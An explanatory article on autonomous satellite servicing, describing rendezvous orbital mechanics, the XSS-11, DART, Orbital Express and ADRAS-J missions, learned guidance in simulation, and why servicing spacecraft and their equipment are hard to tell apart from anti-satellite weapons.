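# Autonomous satellite servicing and the problem of telling help from threat

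## What is satellite servicing, and how does one spacecraft approach another?

Satellite servicing means sending one spacecraft to inspect, refuel, repair, move or extend the life of another that is already in orbit. Most satellites are never serviced. They work until a part fails or the propellant runs out, and their operators then abandon them or use the last of the propellant to move them out of the way. Servicing could save a good deal of expensive hardware. But a spacecraft that can approach a satellite to service it can also approach one without the owner's consent, to photograph it, listen to its signals or damage it. Observers on the ground often cannot tell the purpose of an approach. That question arose in October 2026, when the Russian satellite Cosmos 2612 approached ICEYE-X36, a commercial radar satellite.

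Welcome and unwelcome visits to a satellite require the same skill, which engineers call rendezvous and proximity operations (RPO). *A Lexicon for Outer Space Security*, a 2023 glossary by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) and the private Secure World Foundation, defines the two parts separately. In a rendezvous, spacecraft manoeuvre until their orbits match in plane, altitude and timing. In proximity operations, one spacecraft stays near another on a planned path for as long as the mission requires.

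### What the missions are for

Life extension is the most developed satellite servicing business. Communications satellites in geostationary orbit (GEO, about 35,786 km above the equator) need propellant to hold their position, and it can run out while the electronics still work. Northrop Grumman announced in February 2020 that its Mission Extension Vehicle 1 had docked with one of these satellites, Intelsat 901. A second vehicle docked with Intelsat 10-02 in April 2021, according to Secure World Foundation's *Commercial and Civil Robotic Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2024). NASA (2026) reported that the company's next vehicle, the Mission Robotic Vehicle, lifted off on 21 July 2026. It is meant to fit client satellites with small propulsion pods, according to Spaceflight Now's *Live coverage* (2026).

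Inspection means looking at a satellite up close, to diagnose a fault or to learn what a rival has built. According to *RPO Activities* (Samson, 2026), the United States, Russia and China all inspect satellites, largely for military or intelligence purposes. They do so in both GEO and low Earth orbit (LEO, up to about 2,000 km).

Active debris removal means moving dead satellites and rocket stages out of useful orbits before they hit something. In January 2022, China's SJ-21 satellite towed a defunct navigation satellite, Compass G2, to a higher orbit above the geostationary belt. The European Space Agency (ESA) plans to remove debris from low Earth orbit with its ClearSpace-1 mission.

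### The stages of an approach

ClearSpace-1 is a useful example because *Mission-Centric Requirements Analysis of Model Predictive Control in Spacecraft Rendezvous* (Maier, Cunis and Nguyen, 2026) sets out its plan stage by stage. The mission should launch in 2028. Its target is PROBA-1, an ESA satellite of about 94 kg that launched in 2001 and now orbits at roughly 400 km. Engineers call the approaching spacecraft the chaser.

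The chaser has to match the target's orbital plane, the flat plane through the centre of the Earth in which the orbit lies. If the two spacecraft's planes are tilted against each other, they meet along a line that each spacecraft crosses twice per orbit. To remove the tilt, the chaser fires its engine sideways at one of these crossings and turns its velocity, which is about 7.7 km/s at an altitude of 400 km. Engineers measure a manoeuvre by the change in velocity it produces, called delta-v, because this determines how much propellant it burns. Turning a velocity v through an angle θ requires a delta-v of 2v sin(θ/2), which at that speed is about 134 m/s for one degree and 1,340 m/s for ten. Raising or lowering a circular orbit by 10 km takes less than 6 m/s, because the chaser only has to change its speed slightly and not its direction.

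This is why a rendezvous usually starts with a launch timed for when the target's orbital plane passes over the launch site. An operator who can wait weeks or months has one other option that uses little fuel. The Earth's equatorial bulge slowly rotates orbital planes at a rate that depends on altitude and tilt, so a chaser parked at a different altitude from the target can wait for the two planes to line up.

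Once the chaser shares the target's orbital plane, it may still be on the far side of the planet. To gain on a target ahead of it, the chaser brakes, which drops it into a lower orbit. A satellite completes a lower orbit sooner because the circuit is shorter and because gravity is stronger there, so the satellite has to move faster to stay in orbit. Accelerating towards the target instead lifts the chaser into a higher, slower orbit. *The Delicate Dance of Orbital Rendezvous* (Carroll, 2019) recounts how the astronaut James McDivitt tried this in 1965 with Gemini IV and a spent booster. When he thrusted towards the booster, it seemed to move away and downward.

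On each orbit, a chaser below its target gains 3π times the difference in height. A chaser 10 km lower gains about 94 km every 92-minute orbit, or close to 1,500 km a day, and can make up half the circumference of the orbit in about two weeks. A lower orbit lets it catch up faster but takes more propellant. The same trade-off applies in GEO. Johnson, Roberts and Weeden (2022) note in *Mitigating Noncooperative RPOs in Geosynchronous Orbit* that moving along the belt at one degree a day takes twice the delta-v of moving at half a degree a day. In October 2017, the Russian satellite Luch used only about 5 m/s of delta-v to travel more than five degrees and stop near Athena-Fidus, a French-Italian satellite.

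As the chaser nears the target, it climbs back towards the target's altitude, which slows its drift relative to the target. ClearSpace-1 is to arrive at a point about 30 km behind PROBA-1, where it will switch from steering by its absolute position to steering by its position relative to the target. At first, a camera gives only the target's direction, and a ranging device adds its distance towards the end. Short burns then bring the chaser to within a few hundred metres. Planners choose passively safe paths, meaning that if the engine or the radio fails, the chaser coasts past the target without hitting it.

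ClearSpace-1 will circle PROBA-1 at 50 to 100 m to study its condition and tumbling, then move to a holding point 150 m away along the orbit. According to Johnson and colleagues, the approach in agreed servicing usually pauses at such points until a human operator approves the next step. How much the onboard computer handles between pauses varies by mission.

The chaser is to advance from the holding point in short hops, match PROBA-1's rotation and close four robotic arms around it. It will then stop the tumbling and lower the joined pair's orbit so that both re-enter within five years. The plan includes a rehearsal before each attempt, propellant for three attempts, and one collision avoidance manoeuvre for each.

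Calling off a capture is a normal outcome. In 2026 the American company Katalyst Space sent a spacecraft named LINK to raise the sinking orbit of NASA's Swift telescope. In August, Low (2026) announced in *NASA Updates Next Steps for Commercial Swift Boost Mission* that a fault in the system that points LINK had ruled out any capture. Smith (2026) reported in *Swift Rescue Mission May Not Have Succeeded, But No Regrets* that by late September LINK itself was about to fall back into the atmosphere.

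### The equations of relative motion

Near the target it is easiest to describe the chaser's motion from the target's point of view. Let x be the chaser's height above the target, y its distance ahead along the orbit, and z its distance out of the orbital plane. Let n be the rate at which the target goes round the Earth, in radians per second. One dot over a letter marks a velocity and two dots an acceleration. With the engines off, the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations, in the arrangement that Krantz, Roque and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Actuation Emulation of Scaled Relative Orbital Dynamics on a Free-Flyer*, use, are:

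ẍ = 3n²x + 2nẏ

ÿ = −2nẋ

z̈ = −n²z

A thruster firing adds its own acceleration to the right-hand side of the matching line.

The term 3n²x pushes the chaser away from the target's level, upwards if it is above and downwards if it is below. Carroll calls it a tidal term because it comes from the difference in gravity between the two heights. The terms 2nẏ and −2nẋ are Coriolis terms, which appear because the frame of reference turns once per orbit. They bend the chaser's path, so a chaser moving forward veers up and a chaser moving up veers back. The term −n²z acts like a spring that pulls the chaser towards the target's orbital plane, so a small tilt between the orbits makes the chaser swing from side to side once per orbit. No term contains y itself, so being ahead or behind produces no force, and a chaser can stay 150 m behind the target on the same orbit using almost no propellant.

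The equations assume a circular orbit, a separation that is small compared with the orbit's radius, and no effects from air drag or Earth's equatorial bulge. Maier and colleagues judge the equations good enough when the spacecraft are within 10 km of each other.

Take a target at 400 km, where n is 0.00113 radians per second and one orbit lasts 92.4 minutes. Put a chaser 100 m directly above it, motionless relative to it, and switch the engines off. The equations then give

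x = 100 (4 − 3 cos nt) metres

y = −600 (nt − sin nt) metres

After half an orbit, the chaser is 700 m above the target and nearly 1.9 km behind it. After a full orbit, it is back to 100 m above the target but 3.8 km behind, and it falls another 3.8 km behind with each further orbit.

If the chaser starts from the same place with a backward push of 2nx, or 0.23 m/s, the drift vanishes. The chaser then traces a closed ellipse around the target, 200 m tall and 400 m long, and in this idealised model it keeps doing so without using more fuel. Hovering at the 100 m mark, however, takes a constant downward thrust that adds up to a velocity change of about 2 m/s per orbit, or 33 m/s per day.

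Krantz and colleagues reproduced this contrast on a laboratory floor, using a vehicle that floated on air bearings while propellers supplied the orbital accelerations. Its thrusters fired continually to hold it at three fixed points near an imaginary target, but almost stopped firing once it followed the natural ellipses. In the ClearSpace-1 study, controllers that used the natural paths needed roughly 40 to 99 per cent less fuel than standard ones, but took longer. Steering straight at the target works only at very short range. By Carroll's formula, a chaser that does this at 1 m/s from 200 m away on the same orbit misses by about 45 m, while from 40 m it misses by less than 2 m.

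### Slow company and chance passes

Two satellites in LEO that cross paths by chance pass each other very fast. If both follow circular orbits at 400 km, their relative speed at the crossing is 2v sin(θ/2), where v is their orbital speed and θ is the angle between their orbital planes. This is also the change in velocity needed to move from one plane to the other. At 30 degrees, they pass at about 4 km/s and spend at most five seconds within 10 km of each other. At 90 degrees, they pass at nearly 11 km/s and are within that distance for under two seconds.

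To stay within 10 km of another satellite for hours, a satellite needs almost the same orbital plane, altitude and position along the orbit. This rarely happens by chance. It usually means that someone chose the launch time or used delta-v to match the orbits, so slow relative motion over hours usually indicates a deliberate approach. Samson argues on similar grounds that the delta-v an approach requires is often a better guide to a possible threat than how close the satellite gets.

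Satellites can approach each other slowly by accident. Those from a single launch start out in nearly the same orbit and can drift past one another. In GEO, most satellites share nearly the same orbit and unplanned close passes happen often. Johnson and colleagues warn that deliberate passes are hard to distinguish from these. A deliberate approach can also be fast, since an attacker doesn't need to stop beside the target. Johnson and colleagues point out that a military mission might approach at higher speed to leave the other side less time to react.

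### Uncooperative, unconsented, dual-use, dual-purpose

Engineers and policy writers use the word "noncooperative" differently. In *GPU-Accelerated Astrodynamics World Models for Spacecraft Rendezvous and Proximity Operations*, Eddy, Ward and colleagues (2026) call a target cooperative if it exchanges navigation data with the chaser, and an operation non-cooperative if the chaser has only its own sensors. Johnson and colleagues call an approach noncooperative when the two parties have no prior agreement. Because the engineering definition depends on equipment and the policy definition on permission, an approach can be noncooperative in one sense but not the other.

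For clarity, an *uncooperative target* should mean an object that offers no navigation or docking aid, and an *unconsented approach* should mean one that the object's operator has not permitted. PROBA-1 is an uncooperative target, but ESA owns it and is paying for its removal, so its removal has the necessary consent. Luch stayed beside Athena-Fidus without consent, which the French government publicly called espionage. An unconsented approach can also be made to a cooperative target, because docking marks that an owner fits for a chosen servicer would guide any other spacecraft just as well.

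Two other terms describe the spacecraft itself. In the lexicon, UNIDIR and Secure World Foundation use *dual-use* for objects that serve both military and civilian users, such as navigation satellites. *Dual-purpose* objects are designed for a benign task, such as debris removal or servicing, but could be used to cause harm. ClearSpace-1, with its four arms, would be dual-purpose even if no military ever used it. An object can be both, such as a satellite that has military and civilian customers and is agile enough to ram another satellite.

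Not everyone accepts the distinction, and neither term has a fixed meaning in international law. Samson, who co-edited the lexicon, quotes a 2024 report in which United Nations government experts discuss how hard it is to verify "dual-use systems", and she applies the passage to RPO technology. The definition of dual-purpose is also hard to apply in practice, because it depends on what the designers meant the object to do, which sensors cannot measure.

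### How observers track satellites

Radars, optical telescopes and laser-ranging stations each measure a satellite's position for part of its orbit, and analysts fit an orbit to the combined observations. The United States publishes much of its catalogue of tracked objects through a service called Space-Track, traditionally as two-line element sets (TLEs). Each TLE has two lines of 69 characters, which give the object's catalogue number, the time of the estimate, the orbit's tilt, orientation and shape, the object's position along the orbit, the number of circuits per day and a figure for air drag. Anyone can feed these numbers into a standard model to predict where the object will be.

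A TLE does not state its own error. In LEO the error is typically around a kilometre at the time of the estimate, and it grows with each day of prediction. A TLE therefore cannot show the 100 m loop worked out above. It is much better at showing that two satellites keep pace with each other, because a height difference of just 100 m between circular orbits separates them by nearly 15 km a day. A TLE also describes only free flight, so once a satellite fires its engine, the published set is wrong until sensors find the satellite again and analysts fit a new orbit. A long series of TLEs can still be informative. Johnson and colleagues used Space-Track data to reconstruct how Luch stayed near Athena-Fidus for over two months and came within 12.5 km on 27 November 2017.

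Space situational awareness means knowing where objects in space are and where they are going. UNIDIR notes that people use the military term "space domain awareness" in two ways. Some use it for the same tracking work when armed forces do it. Others also include an assessment of policies, strategies and intent. Under this wider definition, situational awareness covers the claim that Luch stopped near Athena-Fidus, but assessing the claim that it was spying requires domain awareness.

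## How much do these spacecraft decide for themselves, and why does it matter?

Close to a target, a spacecraft's onboard computer works out most of the engine burns and can break off the approach without waiting for permission. An observer who asks what a manoeuvre was for usually assumes that somebody ordered it, which may be wrong. People still choose which object to visit. They did so on XSS-11, DART, Orbital Express and ADRAS-J, the four missions that make up most of the public record, but the missions differed in how much of the rest was left to software.

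### What the computer does and what people keep

The computer first estimates where the target is, how fast the distance to it is changing and, near the end of the approach, which way the target is turning. This is called relative navigation. At closer range, software can match the camera image against a model of the target's shape, and a lidar can measure the distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Guidance software uses these estimates to choose which thrusters to fire and for how long.

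Fault detection software compares the spacecraft's readings with limits that engineers set before launch. The Japanese debris removal company Astroscale (2024) says that if the software on its inspection satellite ADRAS-J finds an anomaly while the target is closer than a set threshold, the satellite performs an abort, a burn that carries it away from the target. Astroscale prepared several kinds of abort for different positions and directions of travel.

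Controllers usually give the go-ahead at each holding point and decide whether to make the capture. The team behind Orbital Express, an American test in 2007, called such permissions "approval to proceed". According to Defense Industry Daily's *Orbital Express*, the spacecraft needed several approvals at its lowest levels of autonomy and none at its highest. The number of approvals is a crude measure, but it is more informative to an outsider than the word "autonomous", which engineers apply to everything from a timed sequence of commands to a spacecraft that plans its own route.

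### Why controllers cannot simply fly it from the ground

A spacecraft at 400 km orbits every 92 minutes and stays above a ground station's horizon for about ten minutes at most. On many orbits it never comes into the station's view. More stations or relay satellites shorten the gaps between contacts. In GEO the problem mostly disappears, because one station keeps the satellite in view all day and a signal makes the round trip in about a quarter of a second.

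Even with a good link, a human controller would struggle to keep up with the final approach. In their ClearSpace-1 simulations, Maier and colleagues recalculate the thrust every two minutes during the approach from 10 km, about once a minute when entering the fly-around, and every ten seconds over the last 150 m. At a slower rate, the chaser could drift out of its approach corridor between updates. Over those last 150 m, a controller would have ten seconds to download each image, judge the attitude of a tumbling satellite and send a correction. Mahendrakar, White and Tiwari (2024) similarly argue in *SpY*, a paper on identifying satellite parts, that image recognition has to run on board to avoid the lag of ground control.

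### XSS-11 and DART, 2005

The US Air Force launched XSS-11, a satellite of about 100 kg, on 11 April 2005. Its onboard software planned the satellite's own manoeuvres around a target. In *Minotaur rocket launches U.S. military spacecraft* (Ray, 2005), the programme manager, Harold Baker, said his team would begin with "many, many ground decision points" and remove them as the software's plans proved to agree with the tools on the ground. By the end, he hoped to tell the satellite what to do and leave the rest to it.

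Kleiman (2005) reported in *Cutting edge micro-satellite achieves milestones* that by November XSS-11 had come within 500 m of its own spent rocket stage, which had no navigation aids, and circled it more than 75 times. The Air Force had already halved the control team. It is less clear how far the experiment went after that. The U.S. Air Force's *XSS-11 Micro Satellite* (2011), a fact sheet from after the satellite had stopped working, calls the flight a success. But it does not say how many decision points were left at the end, and it still describes the planned visits to other dead American objects in the future tense.

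NASA launched DART (Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology) four days after XSS-11. DART could not receive commands, so its controllers had no role in the flight. It was meant to approach MUBLCOM, a working American satellite that carried reflectors and a GPS receiver, and manoeuvre around it for most of a day. Less than 11 hours into the flight, DART hit MUBLCOM.

NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* traces the collision to a chain of navigation errors. DART's software kept a running estimate of its position and speed and compared it with sensor measurements. When the two differed too much, the software discarded the estimate and started again from the main GPS receiver's readings. That receiver's velocity reading was wrong by about 0.6 m/s because of a known bug that the team had never fixed. Each reset therefore reintroduced the error and the estimate diverged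 again, so the software reset about every three minutes for the rest of the mission.

A setting called the gain determined how much weight the software gave to new measurements relative to its own estimate. The team had lowered the gain shortly before launch without proper testing, and investigators found that the original setting would have broken the cycle. Simulations before the flight had missed the problem because the simulated receiver measured velocity perfectly.

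Bad navigation made DART fire its thrusters constantly and also led to the crash. To switch its close-range sensor to full operation, DART had to pass through an imaginary sphere 6.3 m in radius, 200 m behind MUBLCOM. It missed the sphere by less than 2 m. The sensor kept supplying accurate directions to MUBLCOM but never the distance, so DART steered straight at the satellite without being able to measure how far away it was. At impact, DART was closing at 1.5 m/s, while its navigation system estimated that it was 130 m away and retreating at 0.3 m/s.

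DART had collision avoidance software, which activated 83 seconds before impact. It failed because it used the same faulty navigation data as the guidance system. The investigators recommended that future spacecraft of this kind carry a collision sensor fully independent of the main navigation sensors. Ground controllers had noticed the navigation trouble hours earlier and watched the propellant run down, but they had no way to intervene.

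### Orbital Express, 2007

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, launched the two Orbital Express spacecraft in March 2007. ASTRO was the servicer, and NextSat, which had no engines, stood in for the satellite being serviced. The team required many approvals at first and removed them step by step. In early May, Boeing (2007), which built ASTRO, announced that ASTRO had backed 10 m away from NextSat, kept pace with it for an orbit and captured it again with no intervention from the ground and no navigation data from NextSat.

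In the next test, the computer that processed ASTRO's sensor data failed when the two spacecraft were about 10 m apart, Clark (2007) reported in *Computer problem interrupts satellite servicing demo*. ASTRO's software began an automatic abort that should have taken it to a point about 120 m from NextSat. But as the ground team began to respond, ASTRO went into free drift and the pair coasted several kilometres apart. Controllers switched to a spare computer and worked out a route back, and ASTRO flew the last part of the route and docked by itself.

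In June 2007, ASTRO circled NextSat at a distance of up to 120 m and captured it without any human approval (SpaceRef, *Orbital Express Status 17 June 2007*, 2007). One of ASTRO's main close-range instruments was the same type of sensor that had never fully switched on aboard DART (Howard, Heaton et al., *Orbital Express Advanced Video Guidance Sensor*). Controllers still stepped in briefly during a later docking to line up the ports (Clark, *In-space satellite servicing tests come to an end*, 2007). Boeing's final tally lists six rendezvous exercises, with starting distances from 12 m to 400 km, and includes both automatic aborts and aborts commanded from the ground (Leinz, *Orbital Express Program Summary*, 2012).

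### ADRAS-J, 2024

ADRAS-J's target was neither built for the test, as NextSat was, nor fitted with reflectors, as MUBLCOM was. It was the upper stage of a Japanese H-IIA rocket, about 11 m long and 3 tonnes in mass, which had been in orbit since 2009. The Japan Aerospace Exploration Agency (JAXA) paid Astroscale to inspect it in preparation for a removal mission. In *Advancing Active Debris Removal* (2025), JAXA's Yamamoto, Okamoto and colleagues explain that they wanted a Japanese object because approaching another country's debris without permission is undesirable. They also wanted one at an altitude of around 600 km, where air drag would soon clear any fragments from an accident.

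JAXA left most reliability standards to the company but set its own rules to prevent collisions. Far from the stage, ADRAS-J had to follow passively safe paths that avoided the stage's keep-out zone. Closer in, it had to stay inside a set corridor. JAXA also required that no single failure could cause a collision. DART would not have met that requirement, since one bad navigation solution disabled both its guidance and its collision avoidance.

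ADRAS-J launched on 18 February 2024. While it was still thousands of kilometres away, Astroscale's operations teams relied on ground observations of the stage. Onboard cameras took over navigation on 9 April, at a distance of several hundred kilometres, and by 23 May the satellite was within 50 m. On its first attempt to fly around the stage, in June, it had covered about a third of the circle when its collision avoidance system detected an attitude anomaly and moved it away. It completed two circuits in July and a third in August. On 30 November it closed from 50 m to about 15 m and held position, but another attitude anomaly triggered an abort before it reached the point from which a future mission would begin a capture.

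Astroscale published much of this information. In its December 2024 release announcing the 15 m approach, Astroscale (2024) dated fourteen milestones to the day and acknowledged that the last approach fell short and that the cause was still under investigation. The company also released close-up images, as JAXA's *CRD2 Phase I / ADRAS-J Update* (2024) confirmed, and video that outsiders could use. *From Images2Mesh* (2026) describes a reconstruction of the rocket stage's three-dimensional shape from that video, although its accuracy could only be judged by eye without an official model for comparison. The record has gaps; in July 2024, for example, the company announced that it had found the cause of the June anomaly but did not name it. Still, readers can learn from these releases which sudden departures were aborts, information that a tracking station could not have supplied.

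ADRAS-J began its descent in March 2026. Astroscale (2026) plans to launch its successor, ADRAS-J2, in fiscal year 2027 to capture and remove the same stage.

### Guidance learned from data

Engineers wrote the rules that these four spacecraft followed. Researchers now want to train neural networks to do some of the work, beginning with recognising what the camera sees. Mahendrakar and colleagues report that the usual networks miss or mislabel parts of a satellite when the lighting or viewing angle differs from the training pictures. This is dangerous if the software mistakes a fragile solar panel for a solid surface to grip. Their method first detects simple shapes, then classifies them by colour and texture, and can label them "unknown". Combining this method with a standard network raised the share of parts detected by 23.4 per cent in tests on a laboratory mock-up.

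Eddy and colleagues went further in September 2026 and trained a *world model*, a network that predicts a spacecraft's next sensor readings if it fires its thrusters in a given way. They trained it on 500,000 simulated time steps, about seven hours of flight, of a capsule moving near the International Space Station. In some flights the capsule moved at random, in some it circled the station, and in some it tried to dock. About half of the docking attempts ended in recorded collisions, so the training data also included failures.

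A conventional planner uses the model to choose a route. It generates 128 possible sequences of thruster commands, uses the model to predict where each would lead, and blends them into one plan, giving more weight to those that score well. The capsule carries out the first few steps and takes new readings, and then the planner starts again.

The test used eight docking ports, three of which did not appear in the training flights, with 50 attempts at each. An attempt counted as a success if the capsule came within 1 m of the port without touching the station. The world model succeeded in 53 per cent of attempts, compared with 29 per cent for a controller trained by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method. At the three unfamiliar ports, the success rates were 40 and 17 per cent respectively.

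These results fall far short of flight standards. The capsule struck the station's simulated structure in 39 per cent of attempts at the familiar ports and 60 per cent at the others. When Eddy and colleagues also required a safe speed, angle and rotation, the older method overtook the world model, succeeding in 36 per cent of attempts at the familiar ports against 13 per cent. They attribute much of this to tuning, which may be right, but they have not shown it. The docking trials also assumed the precise navigation that a cooperative target makes possible. All the work was done in simulation, and Eddy and colleagues know of no earlier use of world models in space operations.

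Military customers want spacecraft that can move quickly. In *U.S. Military and Intelligence Rendezvous and Proximity Operations Fact Sheet*, Samson and Brett (2025) expected an American programme called Victus Haze to advance rapidly launched spacecraft for close approaches by late 2025. True Anomaly's *Mission Complete* describes the company's Jackal spacecraft, in orbit since May 2026, as a new capability for the US Space Force, developed at the pace "warfighters need", and reports several software updates after launch. Such updates could change how much a spacecraft does without permission, and nobody tracking it from outside would see the change. But *Mission Complete* is a supplier's advertising, and it does not establish what the Space Force would let a Jackal do unsupervised.

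### What changes for an observer

More operators can now make close approaches. Secure World Foundation's list of civil and commercial missions has three entries from before 2016 and nine from 2016 to 2023. The operators include two Texas universities and several companies. Two start-ups have since paid for a demonstration of their own. Machi, in *Starfish Space, Impulse Space Perform Autonomous Rendezvous Ops*, reports that the demonstration used a lightweight camera system and came within 1,250 m. According to Ex Terra's *Autonomous Rendezvous and Proximity Mission Completed*, software estimated the relative position from the images and commanded the thrusters in a continuous loop. It is harder to say how much of the growth is due to autonomy, because cheaper launches and new customers must have helped. The halved control team on XSS-11 is direct evidence that automation saves staff, and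 it is reasonable to infer that automation also lets in operators who would otherwise have stayed out.

Autonomy can speed up a spacecraft's reactions, but it hardly shortens the long approach to a target. ADRAS-J's aborts show that a spacecraft can react before any controller does. But ADRAS-J still took almost two months from launch to come within several hundred metres of its target, because orbital mechanics sets the pace. Any loss of warning time would come at the very end. At 1.5 m/s, DART's speed at impact, a spacecraft covers 200 m in a little over two minutes, which is less than one pass over a ground station and could easily fall between two observations. It is still an inference that this would surprise a defender, and controllers could achieve the same surprise without much autonomy by uploading a timed list of commands.

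There is better evidence that a malfunction can be mistaken for a deliberate command. DART struck a satellite that Secure World Foundation describes as military and, according to FlightGlobal, changed the satellite's orbit by between 5.5 and 9.5 km, enough to show up in public tracking data. NASA blamed faulty navigation but withheld the full investigation report under export control rules, so outsiders must largely trust its summary. Almost twenty years later, Secure World Foundation's fact sheet repeats the malfunction finding in its text but labels the mission "unclear if offensive test" in its table.

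The Orbital Express failure was also hard to interpret from the ground. Ted Molczan, an experienced amateur observer in Toronto, watched the gap between ASTRO and NextSat grow to about 5 km over three nights. He was right about the distance, but the mission plan included a later rendezvous from 7 km, so an observer who knew the plan but not about the computer failure could have mistaken the drift for a test running early. *Analysis of the Cosmos 2612* (Buitrago Montenegro, 2026) likewise found that public orbital data could not establish why that satellite approached ICEYE-X36.

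In both American cases, one country owned both spacecraft, so neither case shows a government mistaking a rival's malfunction for an attack. That a government could make this mistake is an inference, though a small one. A state that deliberately rammed a satellite could also blame its own spacecraft's navigation software, and DART makes that excuse believable.

The possibility of two automated spacecraft reacting to each other before people intervene has the least evidence behind it. None of the four missions could have tested it, because MUBLCOM did not manoeuvre, NextSat had no engines, and XSS-11 and ADRAS-J visited spent rocket stages. Eddy and colleagues cite SpaceGym, a 2023 set of simulated games between non-cooperative spacecraft. Researchers can use it to study the problem, but it is not evidence that this has happened in orbit. In Eddy and colleagues' own work, the only other vehicle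 was parked, and they used it to test whether the model could flag something it had not encountered before. The model classified 98 per cent of 45 approaches correctly, but these apparently included the 25 normal ones used to set the alarm threshold.

The outcome would depend largely on the rules each side had programmed. If both spacecraft simply back away when the other comes too close, they separate and the encounter ends, unless they dodge in the same direction. A runaway exchange requires at least one spacecraft that follows the other. A bodyguard satellite, stationed near a valuable one to watch or obstruct visitors, might be programmed to do this. If it moved between the valuable satellite and an inspector, and the inspector's software treated the move as a collision risk and shifted to a new path, the bodyguard would move again. Each burn would be defensive under the rules that triggered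 it, and controllers on both sides might first learn of the exchange at the next ground pass.

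## Why can a servicing satellite and a weapon look alike?

A servicing satellite could do damage with the same cameras, thrusters and gripping device it uses to find, reach and hold a client. Arms control scholars use the term "offence-defence distinguishability" for whether an observer can tell offensive equipment from defensive, but observers often cannot see a servicer's equipment at all.

### The equipment, piece by piece

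In a study for Secure World Foundation, three graduate students at George Washington University examined how someone might misuse servicing and debris removal spacecraft. *An Analysis of the Potential Misuse of Active Debris Removal, On-Orbit Servicing* (Alver, Garza and May, 2019) lists spying with cameras, jamming with communications equipment, and using harpoons or grappling gear to disable a satellite or drag it out of its orbit. Docking probes, refuelling gear and thrusters could also be misused.

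| Equipment | Use in servicing | Possible harmful use | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Finding the target, judging its rotation, diagnosing faults | Photographing a rival's satellite to copy it or find its weak points | How close the spacecraft is, but not where its cameras point |
| Robotic arm | Gripping, repairing, fitting new parts | Bending an antenna, breaking a solar panel, covering a sensor | The arm itself, if another spacecraft takes a sharp enough photograph |
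| Docking probe | Locking on to a client in order to steer it | Towing a satellite away or turning its antennas from the Earth | Two points of light merging, then moving as one |
| Refuelling gear | Pumping propellant into the client's tank | Draining or contaminating the tank | Nothing directly; later manoeuvres may suggest a fuller tank |
| Net or harpoon | Catching debris that is hard to grip | Tangling or piercing a working satellite | Nothing until it fires, then perhaps a new object or fragments |
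| Thrusters | Approaching, holding position, moving the client | Ramming, or spraying exhaust over lenses and solar panels | Larger burns, as changes of orbit, but not the propellant left |
| Radio equipment | Exchanging data with controllers and the client | Eavesdropping, or jamming at close range | A transmitter's signal, if it reaches the observer; almost nothing from a receiver |

A servicing satellite and a weapon can look alike partly because telescopes on the ground see them from so far away. Turbulent air usually stops these telescopes from resolving anything smaller than about one arcsecond, which is about 170 m at the distance of geostationary orbit. A satellite there appears as a point of light, and two satellites closer together than that can look like one.

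A photograph taken from orbit can show that two spacecraft have joined, but not why. *China's secretive space plane caught on camera in incredible new photo* (Tingley, 2026) reports that a US military intelligence agency released a photograph in October 2026 of the winged craft docked to a satellite with two solar panels.

Robotic arms attract suspicion whichever country flies them. When Northrop Grumman's Mission Robotic Vehicle launched in July 2026, Udinmwen (2026) warned in *US launches robotic satellite mechanic with dual-use technology* that its arms could someday become anti-satellite weapons. Four months earlier, a Chinese company had launched a commercial servicer with a flexible arm, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* (2026). An arm shows that a spacecraft can handle other objects, an ability needed for both repair and sabotage.

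Radio equipment is less conspicuous and may matter more. Signals weaken with the square of the distance, so a jammer 10 km from a GEO satellite needs only about one thirteen-millionth of the power of a similar jammer on the ground to deliver the same signal strength. It would lose part of this advantage because the satellite's antennas point at the Earth and pick up less from the side. An eavesdropper doesn't need to transmit anything.

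### The Mission Extension Vehicles and the Shijian satellites

Months before the first docking, Intelsat's *Boldly Going Where No One Has Before* (2019) described how Northrop Grumman's Mission Extension Vehicle 1 (MEV-1) would attach to Intelsat 901. MEV-1 would insert a docking mechanism into the satellite's apogee thruster, the engine that satellites of this type use to climb to GEO after launch. Intelsat, the customer, expected the docking about three and a half months after lift-off.

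MEV-1 left Baikonur on a Russian rocket in October 2019, according to *2 private satellites undock after pioneering life-extension mission*, and docked with Intelsat 901 on 25 February 2020. They docked in a graveyard orbit above GEO, where operators park retired satellites, so an accident would have happened away from the busy belt. Intelsat (2020) reported that the satellite was back in service by 17 April, with MEV-1 steering the pair. On 12 April 2021, Intelsat (2021) announced that MEV-2 had docked with Intelsat 10-02 in the client's working position in GEO. In April 2025, Intelsat announced that MEV-1 had returned Intelsat 901 to the graveyard orbit and released it after five extra years of service.

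China launched Shijian-21 (SJ-21) in October 2021 and described it as a test satellite for "space debris mitigation", according to Mühlenbrock (2025), who surveyed servicing programmes for Finabel, an organisation of European army commanders. eoPortal's *Shijian-21 Satellite* describes a reconstruction by the American tracking firm COMSPOC that shows SJ-21 approaching the dead navigation satellite Beidou-2 G2 (Compass G2) in late December and eventually docking with it. Another tracking firm, ExoAnalytic Solutions, reported that a large burn on 22 January 2022 took the dead satellite 3,000 km above the geostationary belt.

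The usual graveyard orbit is only about 300 km above geostationary orbit. Getting there takes about 11 m/s of delta-v, whereas the first burn towards 3,000 km above it takes about 52 m/s. The track fits two explanations. China may have wanted a wide safety margin, or it may have wanted to test how far SJ-21 could move another satellite.

In both MEV-1's last job for Intelsat 901 and SJ-21's tow, one spacecraft took hold of another, carried it above GEO and released it. Consent was not in doubt in either case, because Intelsat was a paying customer and China owned both SJ-21 and the satellite it towed. The two cases differ mainly in the public record. Intelsat named the client, the method and a rough date in advance and then reported the result, while China gave a general purpose and left outsiders to reconstruct the event.

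American officials have stressed the danger in SJ-21's tow. The Space Force's fact sheet gives it as an example of "inspection and repair" systems that "could also function as weapons". *Focused on the Threat*, an article by Sodders and Smith for the Space Force's procurement arm, quotes Major Neal Carter, an intelligence officer, who warns that a peaceful appearance "can be just a cover story". It also quotes Scott Theiring of The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that advises the Space Force, who calls the tow "a net benefit" because it removed junk from GEO. Both views can be right, since a useful tow also proves that the tug works. But the phrase "could also function as weapons" is broad enough to cover the Mission Extension Vehicles too.

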